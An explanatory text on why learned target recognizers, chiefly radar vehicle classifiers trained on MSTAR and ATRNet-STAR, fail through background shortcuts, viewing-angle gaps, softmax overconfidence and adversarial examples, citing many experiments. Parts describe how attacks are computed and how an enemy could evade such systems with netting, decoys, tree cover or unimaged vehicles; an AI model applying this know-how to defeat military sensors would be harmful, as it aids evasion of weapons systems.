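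Some misleading correlations in training data are hard to anticipate. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospitals, partly from a metal token in the scans, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. In radar images of vehicles, the ground can provide a similar clue to the vehicle's type, as *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found for several networks trained on MSTAR.

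Collecting more images may not help, because the larger collection can have the same bias. The design of the network matters too. The star-and-moon network connected every pixel to every unit in its first layer. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used position in this way, though it could still have counted white pixels.

### The network that learned the weather

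The most famous example of a shortcut is a story about tanks that probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network on photographs of woods with and without hidden tanks. The network sorts the photographs held back for testing perfectly, then fails on a new set. The photographer took all the tank pictures in one kind of weather and all the others in another, so the network has learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

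*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects many contradictory versions of the story. The tanks appear in sunshine in some and under cloud in others. In still others, the telltale difference is the time of day or how a laboratory developed the film. Some narrators set the events in the early days of neural networks, others in the 1980s or the Gulf War. None of the versions can be traced to a report by anyone who was there. An early printed version, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart in 1992, calls the story a legend, but Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he retold it in a book the same year.

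In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a recognizer for tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal and N. C. Randall published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough that the Army classified the final reports. Neither the paper nor his recollections mention a failure. The group's preliminary studies already used a step that removes differences in overall brightness.

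The weather detail in the tank story seems to have come from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, Fredkin remembered attending a talk in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested there that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. The essay proposes that listeners repeated his suggestion until people took it for a finding. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work, or that Fredkin was right about the network he did hear about. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post, adds that no participant has publicly corrected the story, although it is widely known.

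The essay also argues that a modern network would be unlikely to fail in this way, because developers routinely standardize image brightness and vary it artificially during training. That answers the weather story well, but it doesn't address grass, trees or snow, which differ in texture as well as brightness. The essay accepts that biased image collections are a real problem. Evidence for shortcuts has to come from experiments that other people can repeat, not from the legend.

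### Conditions that the average leaves out

Each image counts equally in the training formula. If 50 of 10,000 training images show vehicles in snow, a network that gets all 50 wrong and everything else right is still 99.5% accurate. Training will improve its answers on snow only if the improvement outweighs any added error on the other images. If no training images show snow, the formula does not directly limit how the network classifies vehicles in snow.

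Statistics offers a limited guarantee. If testers draw enough images at random from a source, the average error on them will be close to the average error on all images from that source. The guarantee no longer holds if the source changes. Many networks still work well in new conditions, but testers have to measure whether a particular network does.

A recognizer with a low average loss can still have a very high loss on particular scenes, such as those with tanks under netting. An enemy with enough netting can exploit this by covering all its tanks.

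### Objects that belong to none of the classes

Many networks that name the type of a vehicle choose from a fixed list. The network computes one score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores *s* into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class *k* = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ).

Suppose a network has three classes and someone shows it a combine harvester, which is in none of them.

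| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | 54.6 | 94% |
| Truck | 1 | 2.7 | 5% |
| Missile launcher | 0 | 1.0 | 2% |

The recognizer gives the harvester a 94% probability of being a tank because the three probabilities have to add up to 100% (those in the table add up to 101% because of rounding). Scores of −4, −7 and −8 would give the same probabilities, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A harvester that resembles a tank very little, and the other two classes even less, can therefore get the same confident label as a real tank. The template matchers of the 1980s and 1990s had the advantage that they could report no match if the best correlation was below the threshold.

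Developers can reject answers with a low top probability, but that rule would not reject this harvester. They can also add a "none of these" class, but it needs training examples, and no collection can contain every tractor, shed, wreck and decoy that a recognizer will meet. A decoy of a new design is an unknown object designed to make the tank score the highest.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates how much room there is for such objects. The researchers started with images of random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step until a network put each image in a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. The results still looked like noise to a person. The network had learned from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and the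 researchers estimated how many independent directions the images in a class can vary in. The estimate was about 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class and about 3,060 for the images that the network confidently placed in that class.

A program had to search for these images, so this doesn't mean that random noise usually gets a confident label, only that the search has an enormous space in which to succeed. The fixed list is not the whole cause, because Salvatore and colleagues found much the same with CLIP, which compares images with any written description. Even a string of meaningless letters had about as many matching images as "a photo of a bedroom".

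### Many small changes that add up

In 2013 researchers found that they could make a network mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that simple arithmetic is enough to produce them.

Take a recognizer that multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adds up the results. Each weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A positive total means "tank". An attacker who knows the weights may change every pixel by only 0.01, which is less than three steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one. Every change then lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, and together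 they lower it by

10,000 × 0.0005 = 5.

If the image originally scored 2, it now scores −3. On the scale such models normally use, the probability of a tank falls from 88% to 5%.

Now suppose that the changes are just as large but random in direction. Some raise the total and some lower it, and most of them cancel out. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of pixels:

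√10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05.

The coordinated change has a hundred times the effect of the random one. So if a tester adds random noise to the images and the recognizer still answers correctly, the tester has learned almost nothing about how it would perform against an attacker.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A linear model trained to distinguish 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the altered ones. The change was large, a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training it on images with random noise left the error rate between 86% and 91%.

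The attacker finds the worst direction for a network with the same calculation the training program uses, applied to the pixels instead of the parameters. The calculation shows whether slightly increasing each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss, and the attacker changes the value in the direction that raises it. This is a white-box attack because it requires the network's parameters. Methods for computing printed patches build on the same idea, but a patch makes large changes in a small area.

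Template matching also multiplies pixels by stored numbers and adds up the results, but it is less fragile because it requires a much closer match. Suppose the pixels of an image typically lie 0.2 above or below its average. If they followed the pattern of the weights perfectly, the total would be 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 100. A template matcher accepts a tank only if the image comes close to that, say with a correlation of 0.95, and a change of 0.01 per pixel can lower that correlation by less than 0.02. The learned recognizer in the example classified the image as a tank on a total of only 2, a match so faint that the same small change can cancel it.

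Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave almost linearly around any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found instead that the network's response bent more often along the direction of the attack than along a random one. The arithmetic that fully explains why linear models are fragile is therefore at best part of the explanation for networks.

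### Defect or fragile feature?

If the faint patterns are accidents of one network, better training might remove them, and an attack computed on that network would probably fail on another. If they are real regularities in the images, other networks will learn them too. An enemy without the recognizer's parameters can then prepare a black-box attack by training a substitute on similar images.

Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on real regularities in the data, which they call non-robust features. These features predict the label on ordinary images, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a network took it for the next class on a fixed list, then gave it that wrong label. To a person, the pictures were plainly mislabelled. A new network trained only on these pictures labelled 43.7% of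 unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random instead, the figure was 63.3%.

The new network could not have learned this from the visible content of the training pictures, which pointed to the wrong answer every time in the version with the fixed list. It must have learned from the faint changes, and they must resemble something in ordinary photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 33.4% and 62.0%.

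Ordinary sturdy features explain some of the effect. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that they could account for at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points in one experiment with random labels, because the alteration adds faint traces of them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the fixed-list version to rule this out.

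Nakkiran (2019) posed a more serious challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by building attacks that exploit only the faults of one network. His program looked for changes that fooled the target network while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starts, still gave the right answer. These attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary attacks fooled the fresh network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with his own attacks, the new network got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right.

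Nakkiran also showed how such a fault can arise. He trained a network to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the training images mislabelled. A simple rule for this task can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. After he trained the network until it reproduced almost every label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse almost any answer. When he stopped training early, before the network had fitted the wrong labels, it was robust. If the same holds for military images, careless labelling could make a recognizer easier to attack without noticeably changing its ordinary test score.

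Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that such faults exist. They had claimed that removing the faults would not be enough, and Nakkiran's experiments do not refute that.

Researchers still dispute how real the fragile features are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks on images that contained only such features, using methods that need no labels, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. The networks learned little of use. With CIFAR-10 images, the fragile features retained as little as 31% of the accuracy that the full images gave, compared with at least 79% for the sturdy ones. Li and Wang's group concluded that the fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That makes them less interesting as facts about the world, but they still matter to armed forces that train recognizers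 on labelled images, because the shortcuts work in that kind of training.

Crawford and colleagues found that an attack's strength affects whether it exploits faults in one network or features that networks share. They compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting parameters. When attacks changed each pixel by up to 3/255, about 40% of the successful ones barely affected the other four networks, which suggests that they exploited faults specific to the attacked network. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%. Printed patches make much stronger changes than either of these attacks, so they may well exploit shared features and work against other networks too, but this experiment did not include patches.

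There are other theories. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir and Melamed, 2021) proposes that training first pulls the boundary between classes very close to all the training images, then makes shallow dents in it to put each image on the right side. Salvatore and colleagues hold that the region a network assigns to each class fills so much of the space of possible images that every image lies close to it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to networks storing more features than they have room for, which makes the features overlap and interfere. It also states that the field has no consensus on the basic mechanism.

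Learned recognizers can have two kinds of weakness, which call for different tests. Some are faults specific to one network, and others come from features that any network would learn from similar images. Attacks developed on another network will miss the network-specific faults, so testers need the parameters of the recognizer under test. Keeping those parameters secret from an enemy protects against attacks on these faults but gives much less protection against attacks on the shared features.

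### Training against the worst change

The most direct remedy is to change what training minimizes. In adversarial training, the program looks for the most damaging change *δ* to each image, within a set limit, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image:

minimize over *θ* the average of [max over allowed *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*)].

In adversarial training, the search for the worst-case perturbation reverses fragile features, so relying on them does not reduce the network's loss. Crawford and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show the benefits and drawbacks of this method.

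| Largest change per pixel | Correct after normal training | Correct after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

The gain is large, but the network makes twice as many errors on unaltered images, and the protection weakens as the changes grow. The figures are also upper limits, as Salvatore and colleagues note for all such measurements, because a stronger attack may exist that nobody has tried. The formula still averages over the training images, so it does not help with snow or harvesters. It also covers only the changes the developers chose to allow, and an enemy with netting, paint and plywood has no reason to stay within those limits.

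### The two designs compared

Testers can print out every parameter of a network, but they can't tell from millions of numbers what will set off an alarm. They can also map the pixels that most affected an answer. But Ilyas and colleagues warn that as long as a network relies on features that mean nothing to people, no explanation can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to a reader. A map that shows only a neat outline of a tank may therefore leave out part of the reason for the answer.

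Hand-coded recognizers are easier to inspect than learned ones, but only by degree. Nobody reads through a whole library of 3,600 templates, though an engineer can look at any one of them and see a tank.

| | Hand-coded recognizer | Learned recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers specify | The target's traits and their limits, or the templates | The labelled images, the network's layout and the loss function |
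| What testers can inspect | The rule itself, and which condition an object met | The parameters and the answers to chosen images, but no readable rule |
| What a deceiver must know | The traits that the sensor measures, or how the real target looks to it | The parameters, or enough similar images to train a substitute; for a shortcut, a good guess about the training scenes |
| How engineers repair a fault | Change a limit or a template, or add a sensor, then recheck the cases affected | Collect images of the failure and retrain, then retest everything, since any answer may have changed |

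## Experiments on stored images: backgrounds, scenes and viewing angles

An experimenter can test whether a network relies on a shortcut, which its parameters do not show, by hiding part of an image and seeing how the answers change. Stored images suit such experiments because anyone with the same files can repeat them. More than half of radar recognition studies still rely on MSTAR, an American image collection from the 1990s, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

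### How scores on MSTAR reached 99%

The standard MSTAR test covers ten types of vehicle: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. An aircraft imaged them from all sides at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Each image is a small square cut from a larger scene, with one vehicle in the middle. Researchers train networks on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test them on 3,203 images taken at 15°.

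A two-degree change in viewing angle alters a radar image only a little. The same individual vehicles appear in both the training and test sets, on similar ground. Every image contains one of the ten types, so a network never has to report that an image has no target. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, add that researchers know the test images in advance, which makes the evaluation unrealistic. They also counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the harder ones, so published scores are often not comparable.

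Networks reached 99% accuracy gradually. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) compared several networks. A simple convolutional network got 91.5% of the test images right, and a larger one, ResNet18, got 95.7%. A-ConvNet, which was designed for radar, got 98.4%, partly by enlarging a small training set. It trains on squares of 88 × 88 pixels cut at random from images of 128 × 128. Each square can sit in 41 positions across and 41 down, so one image yields 1,681 slightly different ones. Newer networks first trained on millions of photographs do better still. One of these, ConvNeXt-Small, scored 99.1% in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a study by Mousa Shaya.

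### The ground gives away the vehicle

Researchers questioned scores like these about ten years before deep networks came to radar recognition. As Shaya recounts, R. Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods did well on MSTAR by using the ground, which looked the same in the training and test images. They warned against expecting similar results in real conditions. A template that includes some of the ground around a tank has the same fault, because that ground counts toward the match.

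Later researchers measured how the background affects neural networks. Shaya reports that in 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on pieces of ground with no vehicle in them, and it named the right vehicle more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In the same year, Heiligers and Huizing mapped which pixels most affected the answers of a network that was 97.6% accurate, and found that it relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicle types.

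In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested a network trained on whole images by blacking out parts of the test images. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow (the dark area behind it that the pulses do not reach) and the surrounding ground.

| Parts left visible | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and ground | 98% |
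| Vehicle and ground | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and ground | 27% |
| Vehicle | 34% |
| Ground | 23% |
| Shadow | 16% |

Hiding the ground lowered accuracy nearly as much as hiding the vehicle, but the results varied widely by vehicle type. The network recognized 99% of the anti-aircraft guns but only 6% of the BTR-70 troop carriers when shown the vehicle alone. It recognized 70% of the BTR-70s and 97% of the trucks when shown only the ground. The truck figure may be misleading, because Belloni and colleagues suspect that the network answered "truck" whenever it was uncertain.

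Black patches also affect the result themselves, because the network's training images had none. Masking images tests which parts a trained network uses. To test what information the visible part contains, one can train a new network on masked images. Heiligers and Huizing did this with images that contained only the vehicle, and the network scored 97.2%, against 34% in the table above. So the vehicle carries enough information to identify it, but a network trained on whole images may not be able to identify it from the vehicle alone.

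Li and colleagues wanted a single number for the share of each region. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It reveals the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each region adds when its turn comes. The figures from Belloni and colleagues can serve as an example, on the assumption that an entirely black image would get the right answer 10% of the time. There are six possible orders. The ground comes first in two of them and adds 23 − 10 = 13 points. In one order it follows the vehicle and adds 65 − 34 = 31, and in another it follows the shadow and adds 27 − 16 = 11. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 98 − 33 = 65. Its Shapley value is the average:

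(13 + 13 + 31 + 11 + 65 + 65) / 6 = 33 points.

The same sum gives 41.5 points for the vehicle and 13.5 for the shadow, so the ground accounts for 37.5% of the 88-point total.

Li and colleagues applied the method to the score that a network gives the correct type, before softmax turns it into a probability. Across eight networks, the ground's contribution ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of them it exceeded the vehicle's. Brightness was part of the cause. The ratio of the vehicle's average brightness to the ground's differed between vehicle types, but for each type it was nearly the same in the training and test sets, so the networks could use it to identify the type. Li and colleagues then rescaled the ground's brightness in every image so that the vehicle was always about 3.5 to 5 times as bright. The ground's contribution fell, but the larger networks still used its texture.

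It is less clear why the ground should differ between types. The MSTAR images come from more than one site, although writers often describe them as the product of one grass field. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) found two sites in the information stored with the images, Redstone Arsenal in 1995 and Eglin Air Force Base in 1996. Of the 11 types of object in their selection, three came from Redstone and eight from Eglin. A program that could only identify the site, and then guessed among the types from there, would be right about 18% of the time instead of 9%. That is far too low to account for the scores programs achieve from the ground alone, so the ground must also vary between vehicles at the same site. Li and colleagues mention that the height, thickness and water content of vegetation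 change a radar echo. The records that might settle the question are not public.

### The same test on a newer collection

Liu and Li's group at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. A drone-mounted radar imaged 40 types of civilian car, bus, truck and special vehicle in a city, a factory area, woodland, bare soil and sandstone. It used two radar bands and depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. The vehicles are not exactly centered in the images. The official total is 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Shaya used the 97,375 images in one of them.

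Shaya trained networks on four kinds of input, the first being the whole image. The background-only input had a black square over the vehicle, and the vehicle-only input was black everywhere outside that square. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a test, so its size could not reveal whether the vehicle was a car or a bus. Its position could still be a clue if vehicles of some types tended to be off-centre in the same way in the drone's images. The fourth input therefore showed only the square's position, with no radar image. Each figure below is the average of three training runs with ConvNeXt-Small, with the same masking in training and testing.

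| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square only | not applicable | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, enlarging the black square from 64 to 96 pixels on a side lowered accuracy only from 74.9% to 73.3%, although the larger square left a frame of ground just 16 pixels wide. Belloni and colleagues had pointed out that some of the signal near a vehicle might come from pulses that bounced between the vehicle and the ground, which would carry real information about the vehicle's shape. The small drop suggests that this was not the main explanation, because the larger square should have hidden much of that signal. A small network with no earlier training on photographs also reached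 61.8% from the frame alone.

The background was also informative in ATRNet-STAR, even though the collection has five kinds of scene. This is probably partly because its makers split the images at random for the familiar-scenes test, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Two nearly identical views of a parked van, with the same wall beside it, can therefore end up in different sets, and a network can identify the van just by recognizing the parking place. Shaya made no new random splits for this reason but used the official one unchanged. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of other differences in the background.

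In the new-scenes test, the networks trained on sandstone and bare soil, then had to recognize vehicles in the city, the factory area and the woodland. Whole-image accuracy was 96.8% on images held back from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new scenes. Blacking out the surroundings raised accuracy in the new scenes by eight points, with gains in all three. Accuracy from the background alone was 75.6% in the training scenes but only 6.9% in the new ones, so a network that had learned to rely on the background made extra mistakes in the new scenes.

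But eight points are a small part of the loss. With the surroundings blacked out, accuracy still fell from 94.7% on the familiar scenes to 30.8% on the new ones. The visible square is 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle spans about 45, so some ground remains in the image. The new scenes also change the image of the vehicle itself. Liu and colleagues describe that a building can put a vehicle in its radar shadow, and that echoes from nearby trees can overlap the vehicle's own. These effects could cause errors even in a recognizer that ignored the background completely.

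### A model trained on radar images

ConvNeXt-Small was first trained on photographs, so a network trained on more radar images might rely more on the vehicle. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a network trained once on a large general dataset and then adapted to particular tasks. Its developers trained it to fill in hidden patches in about 180,000 radar images. Shaya adapted it to both collections and repeated the controls.

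On whole images, it scored 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on the familiar scenes of ATRNet-STAR, about the same as ConvNeXt-Small. Given only the background, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, compared with 73.3% and 63.3% for ConvNeXt-Small. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that filling in missing patches teaches a network a great deal about the texture of terrain.

Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more, but the background-only figures show only that it can learn more from the background when it has nothing else to train on. The new-scenes test gives more direct evidence about networks trained on whole images. In that test, SARATR-X scored 16.8%, and hiding the surroundings raised its score to 26.1%, a gain of 9 points compared with 8 for ConvNeXt-Small. The difference is small, but the radar training clearly did not remove SARATR-X's reliance on the background.

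These results are a poor basis for ranking the networks. In the official tests by Liu and colleagues, SARATR-X beat a ConvNeXt network on new scenes, 19.5% to 16.5%, but Shaya found the opposite order. The training method seems to matter as much as the choice of network.

### Gaps between viewing angles

The depression angle changes as an aircraft approaches a vehicle, but a recognizer's developers may have images from only one angle. To measure how much this hurts recognition, Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of the four angles in ATRNet-STAR and tested each network on the angles left out of its training. Every network trained on 230 images of each vehicle type, regardless of the number of angles.

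Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | |

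The size of the gap only partly predicts how much recognition suffers. A 15° gap reduced recognition far less between 30° and 45° than between 45° and 60°, probably because the shadow's length and which parts of the vehicle reflect most strongly change fastest when the radar points steeply down.

Adding training angles did not help. With a 15° gap, average accuracy was 57.9% after training at one angle, 57.5% after two and 56.3% after three. This is because the total number of images was fixed, so adding an angle left fewer images from the others. A network trained only at 30° had 230 images of each type from that angle and scored 71.0% at 45°. When half of the images came from 15° instead, leaving only 115 from the more useful angle, the score fell to 63.9%. Training at 30° and 60°, on either side of the test angle, gave 71.3%, hardly better than 30° alone. It would make sense for a programme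 with a limited number of flights to collect images close to the angles at which the weapon will be used. More angles might help if there were many more images, but Shaya did not test that.

Adding training images from the wrong angle seems to help little. Liu and colleagues trained networks on all the available images from 15°, roughly three times as many as Shaya used. Their ConvNeXt network scored 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°. Compared with the table, that is 9 points better at 30° and slightly worse at 60°, although the training methods also differed. Networks had even more trouble when the vehicle was turned. When the training images covered only a sixth of the circle around each vehicle, no network in the official tests scored above 29% on the rest of the circle.

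Results on MSTAR had been much better. Dong and colleagues trained VGG16, another common network, on images taken at 17°, and it scored 96.4% at 30°. But MSTAR has images from 30° for only a few target types, and the network had to choose among four, compared with 40 in ATRNet-STAR. A US Air Force recognizer also failed at a new angle, so the difficulty is not limited to public benchmarks.

### Vehicles missing from part of the library

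A real collection of reference images has gaps. It might have images of most vehicle types at 60° but lack a few that nobody managed to image from that angle. Shaya imitated this by training networks on images of all 40 types at one angle but only 30 of them at a second. The networks then had to recognize all 40 at the second angle. Shaya repeated the experiment, leaving out different groups of ten, until every type had been missing from the second angle once.

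| First and second angle | Accuracy on a type if no type has images at the second angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types if the other 30 have them | Accuracy on those 30 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

The ten vehicle types with no training images from the test angle did worse when the other 30 types had them. This is because every training image that looks like a view from 60° has one of the 30 labels, so the network can lower its loss by giving the other ten types low scores whenever it detects that angle. In the last row of the table, the network labeled 89.5% of the images of the missing types as one of the 30, compared with 75% for random guessing.

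If all types are equally common, overall accuracy at 60° in the last row is about 54%, up from 22% when no type had images at that angle. A tester who looked only at this average would see a great improvement and miss that the vehicles without such images had become harder to recognize. An army that knew which of its vehicles the other side had never imaged from above could send those.

Shaya proposes a simple safeguard that uses the known viewing angle. For each candidate type, the system calculates the gap between that angle and the angle of the nearest reference image, and passes the case to an analyst if the gap is large. The check has to include types that the network did not choose, because the wrong answer is usually a vehicle with reference images at exactly that angle. The check does not help when the vehicle is missing from the library.

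### What the cropped images leave out

All these experiments start after someone has found the vehicle and cropped a small square around it. A recognizer in a weapon has to search a whole landscape first, and most of its false alarms come from that search. ATRNet-STAR marks the position of each vehicle, so Liu and colleagues could test networks that had to locate the vehicle as well as name it, though still in small cropped images that each contained a vehicle. On a standard scale from 0 to 100 that combines both tasks, the best result was 95.5 in familiar scenes and 37.2 in new ones.

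The vehicles in the newer collection are civilian. They have no rotating turrets, and none were dug in or covered with nets. The research team parked them a set distance apart so that each could be seen separately. To simulate hidden vehicles in MSTAR, researchers usually black out part of the image, but Liu and colleagues show that this looks quite different from a vehicle actually covered by a tree.

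Nobody in these scenes tried to deceive the radar, either. The new-scenes score is an average over three places that the researchers picked. The woodland was the hardest in the official tests, where seven of ten networks correctly identified fewer than 7% of the vehicles. Shaya's ConvNeXt-Small identified 20% there, so the exact figure depends a good deal on training. Even without knowing that figure, a commander would have reason to park vehicles under trees.

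### Attempts to remove the background

The obvious remedy is segmentation, which keeps the vehicle's pixels and discards the rest of the image. It barely lowers accuracy on MSTAR, where Heiligers and Huizing still reached 97.2%, and cropping to a square gained Shaya eight points on new scenes. HDANet, a network from Liu and Li's group that learns to outline the vehicle as well as identify it, had the best official score on new scenes, 33.6%. This was about twice the official ConvNeXt network's 16.5%, but HDANet was still wrong about two times in three.

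Segmentation programs also need outlines to learn from, and people find these hard to draw on radar images. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (Jang, Cho and Kim, 2025) presents SlotSAR, a program that learns to separate the vehicle from the ground without outlines. It divides the description of an image into two parts, one for the vehicle and one for the background, and learns by rebuilding the image from both. On ATRNet-STAR, it scored 37% for overlap with the true regions, compared with 32% for the next best method. At that score, a good deal of ground must still be mixed in with the vehicle. The score measures only the separation, not whether recognition improves.

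Another idea is to cut vehicles out and paste them onto other backgrounds during training, so that the ground no longer predicts the vehicle type. Shaya reports that when Geng and colleagues swapped the backgrounds of MSTAR test images in 2023, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%, and that they used swapped backgrounds in training as a remedy. Peng and colleagues trained a network that year to produce the same internal description of a vehicle regardless of the ground it stood on.

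Training on computer-generated images can also remove the link between a vehicle and the ground around it. Kreucher's *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks* trained networks on 806 simulated images of MSTAR vehicles and tested them on 539 real ones. Reducing each image to its 400 brightest pixels, with only a few brightness levels, generally helped. Those pixels are about 2% of the image and mostly show strong reflections from metal, so this step might not help against someone who sets out metal reflectors.

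Dong and colleagues tried to remove the influence of the background inside the network. A network such as VGG16 summarizes an image as a long list of numbers before it decides on a type. Their method, causal regularization, adds a second network that gives each of these numbers a weight, with the aim of turning down those that describe the background. Training then minimizes

ordinary loss + *λ* × loss after weighting,

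where *λ* sets how much the second term counts. A value of 0.1 worked best.

| Test on MSTAR | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test, simple network | 91.5% | 95.6% |
| Standard test, VGG16 | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| Standard test, ResNet18 | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| Standard test, A-ConvNet | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Trained at 17°, tested at 30°, VGG16 | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| Unfamiliar versions of the T-72, VGG16 | 90.9% | 94.0% |

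These gains are real, but they are weak evidence that the method removes the shortcut. Nothing in the formula identifies which numbers describe the background. The second network learns its weights from the same labels and images, in which the background does predict the type, so it could lower the loss by giving the background more weight. It may simply have made the recognizer larger and better. The experiments do not include a change of scene, where removing the shortcut should make a difference. On the standard MSTAR test, a network that did not use the background would lose a helpful clue and might score slightly lower.

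The researchers also disagree about whether the background helps on MSTAR. Dong and colleagues found that their networks did better when trained on only the central part of each image, and took this as proof that the background does harm. But Shaya's network did slightly better with the background, scoring 99.1% on whole images and 98.5% on the vehicle alone. Its earlier training on photographs or its training on shifted copies of each image might have made it better at handling the extra pixels.

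### Models that combine images and language

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and responds in text. It is trained on huge numbers of captioned images, so it may have learned what a T-72 is before it is shown a radar image of one. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested several of these models without training them for the task. On one set of images, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 55% and 65%, and the best open model, CogVLM, scored between 49% and 58%. Asking the models to reason in steps raised most of the scores by a few points. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

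Ramirez and colleagues further trained LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 3,112 MSTAR images taken at 17° and tested it on 2,778 taken at 15°. They changed the labels to the spellings used in Wikipedia, such as "BMP-2" instead of "BMP2", because those were probably in the model's earlier training data. The model identified detailed qualities of the targets with 98% accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues warn that the two collection sites may have skewed the results. A model that can name a vehicle in a sentence can still be relying on the background, such as grass, to identify it. Shaya's controls would help determine whether this happened, but they would require two extra training runs for each test.

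## Experiments with adversarial patches, on screen and in print

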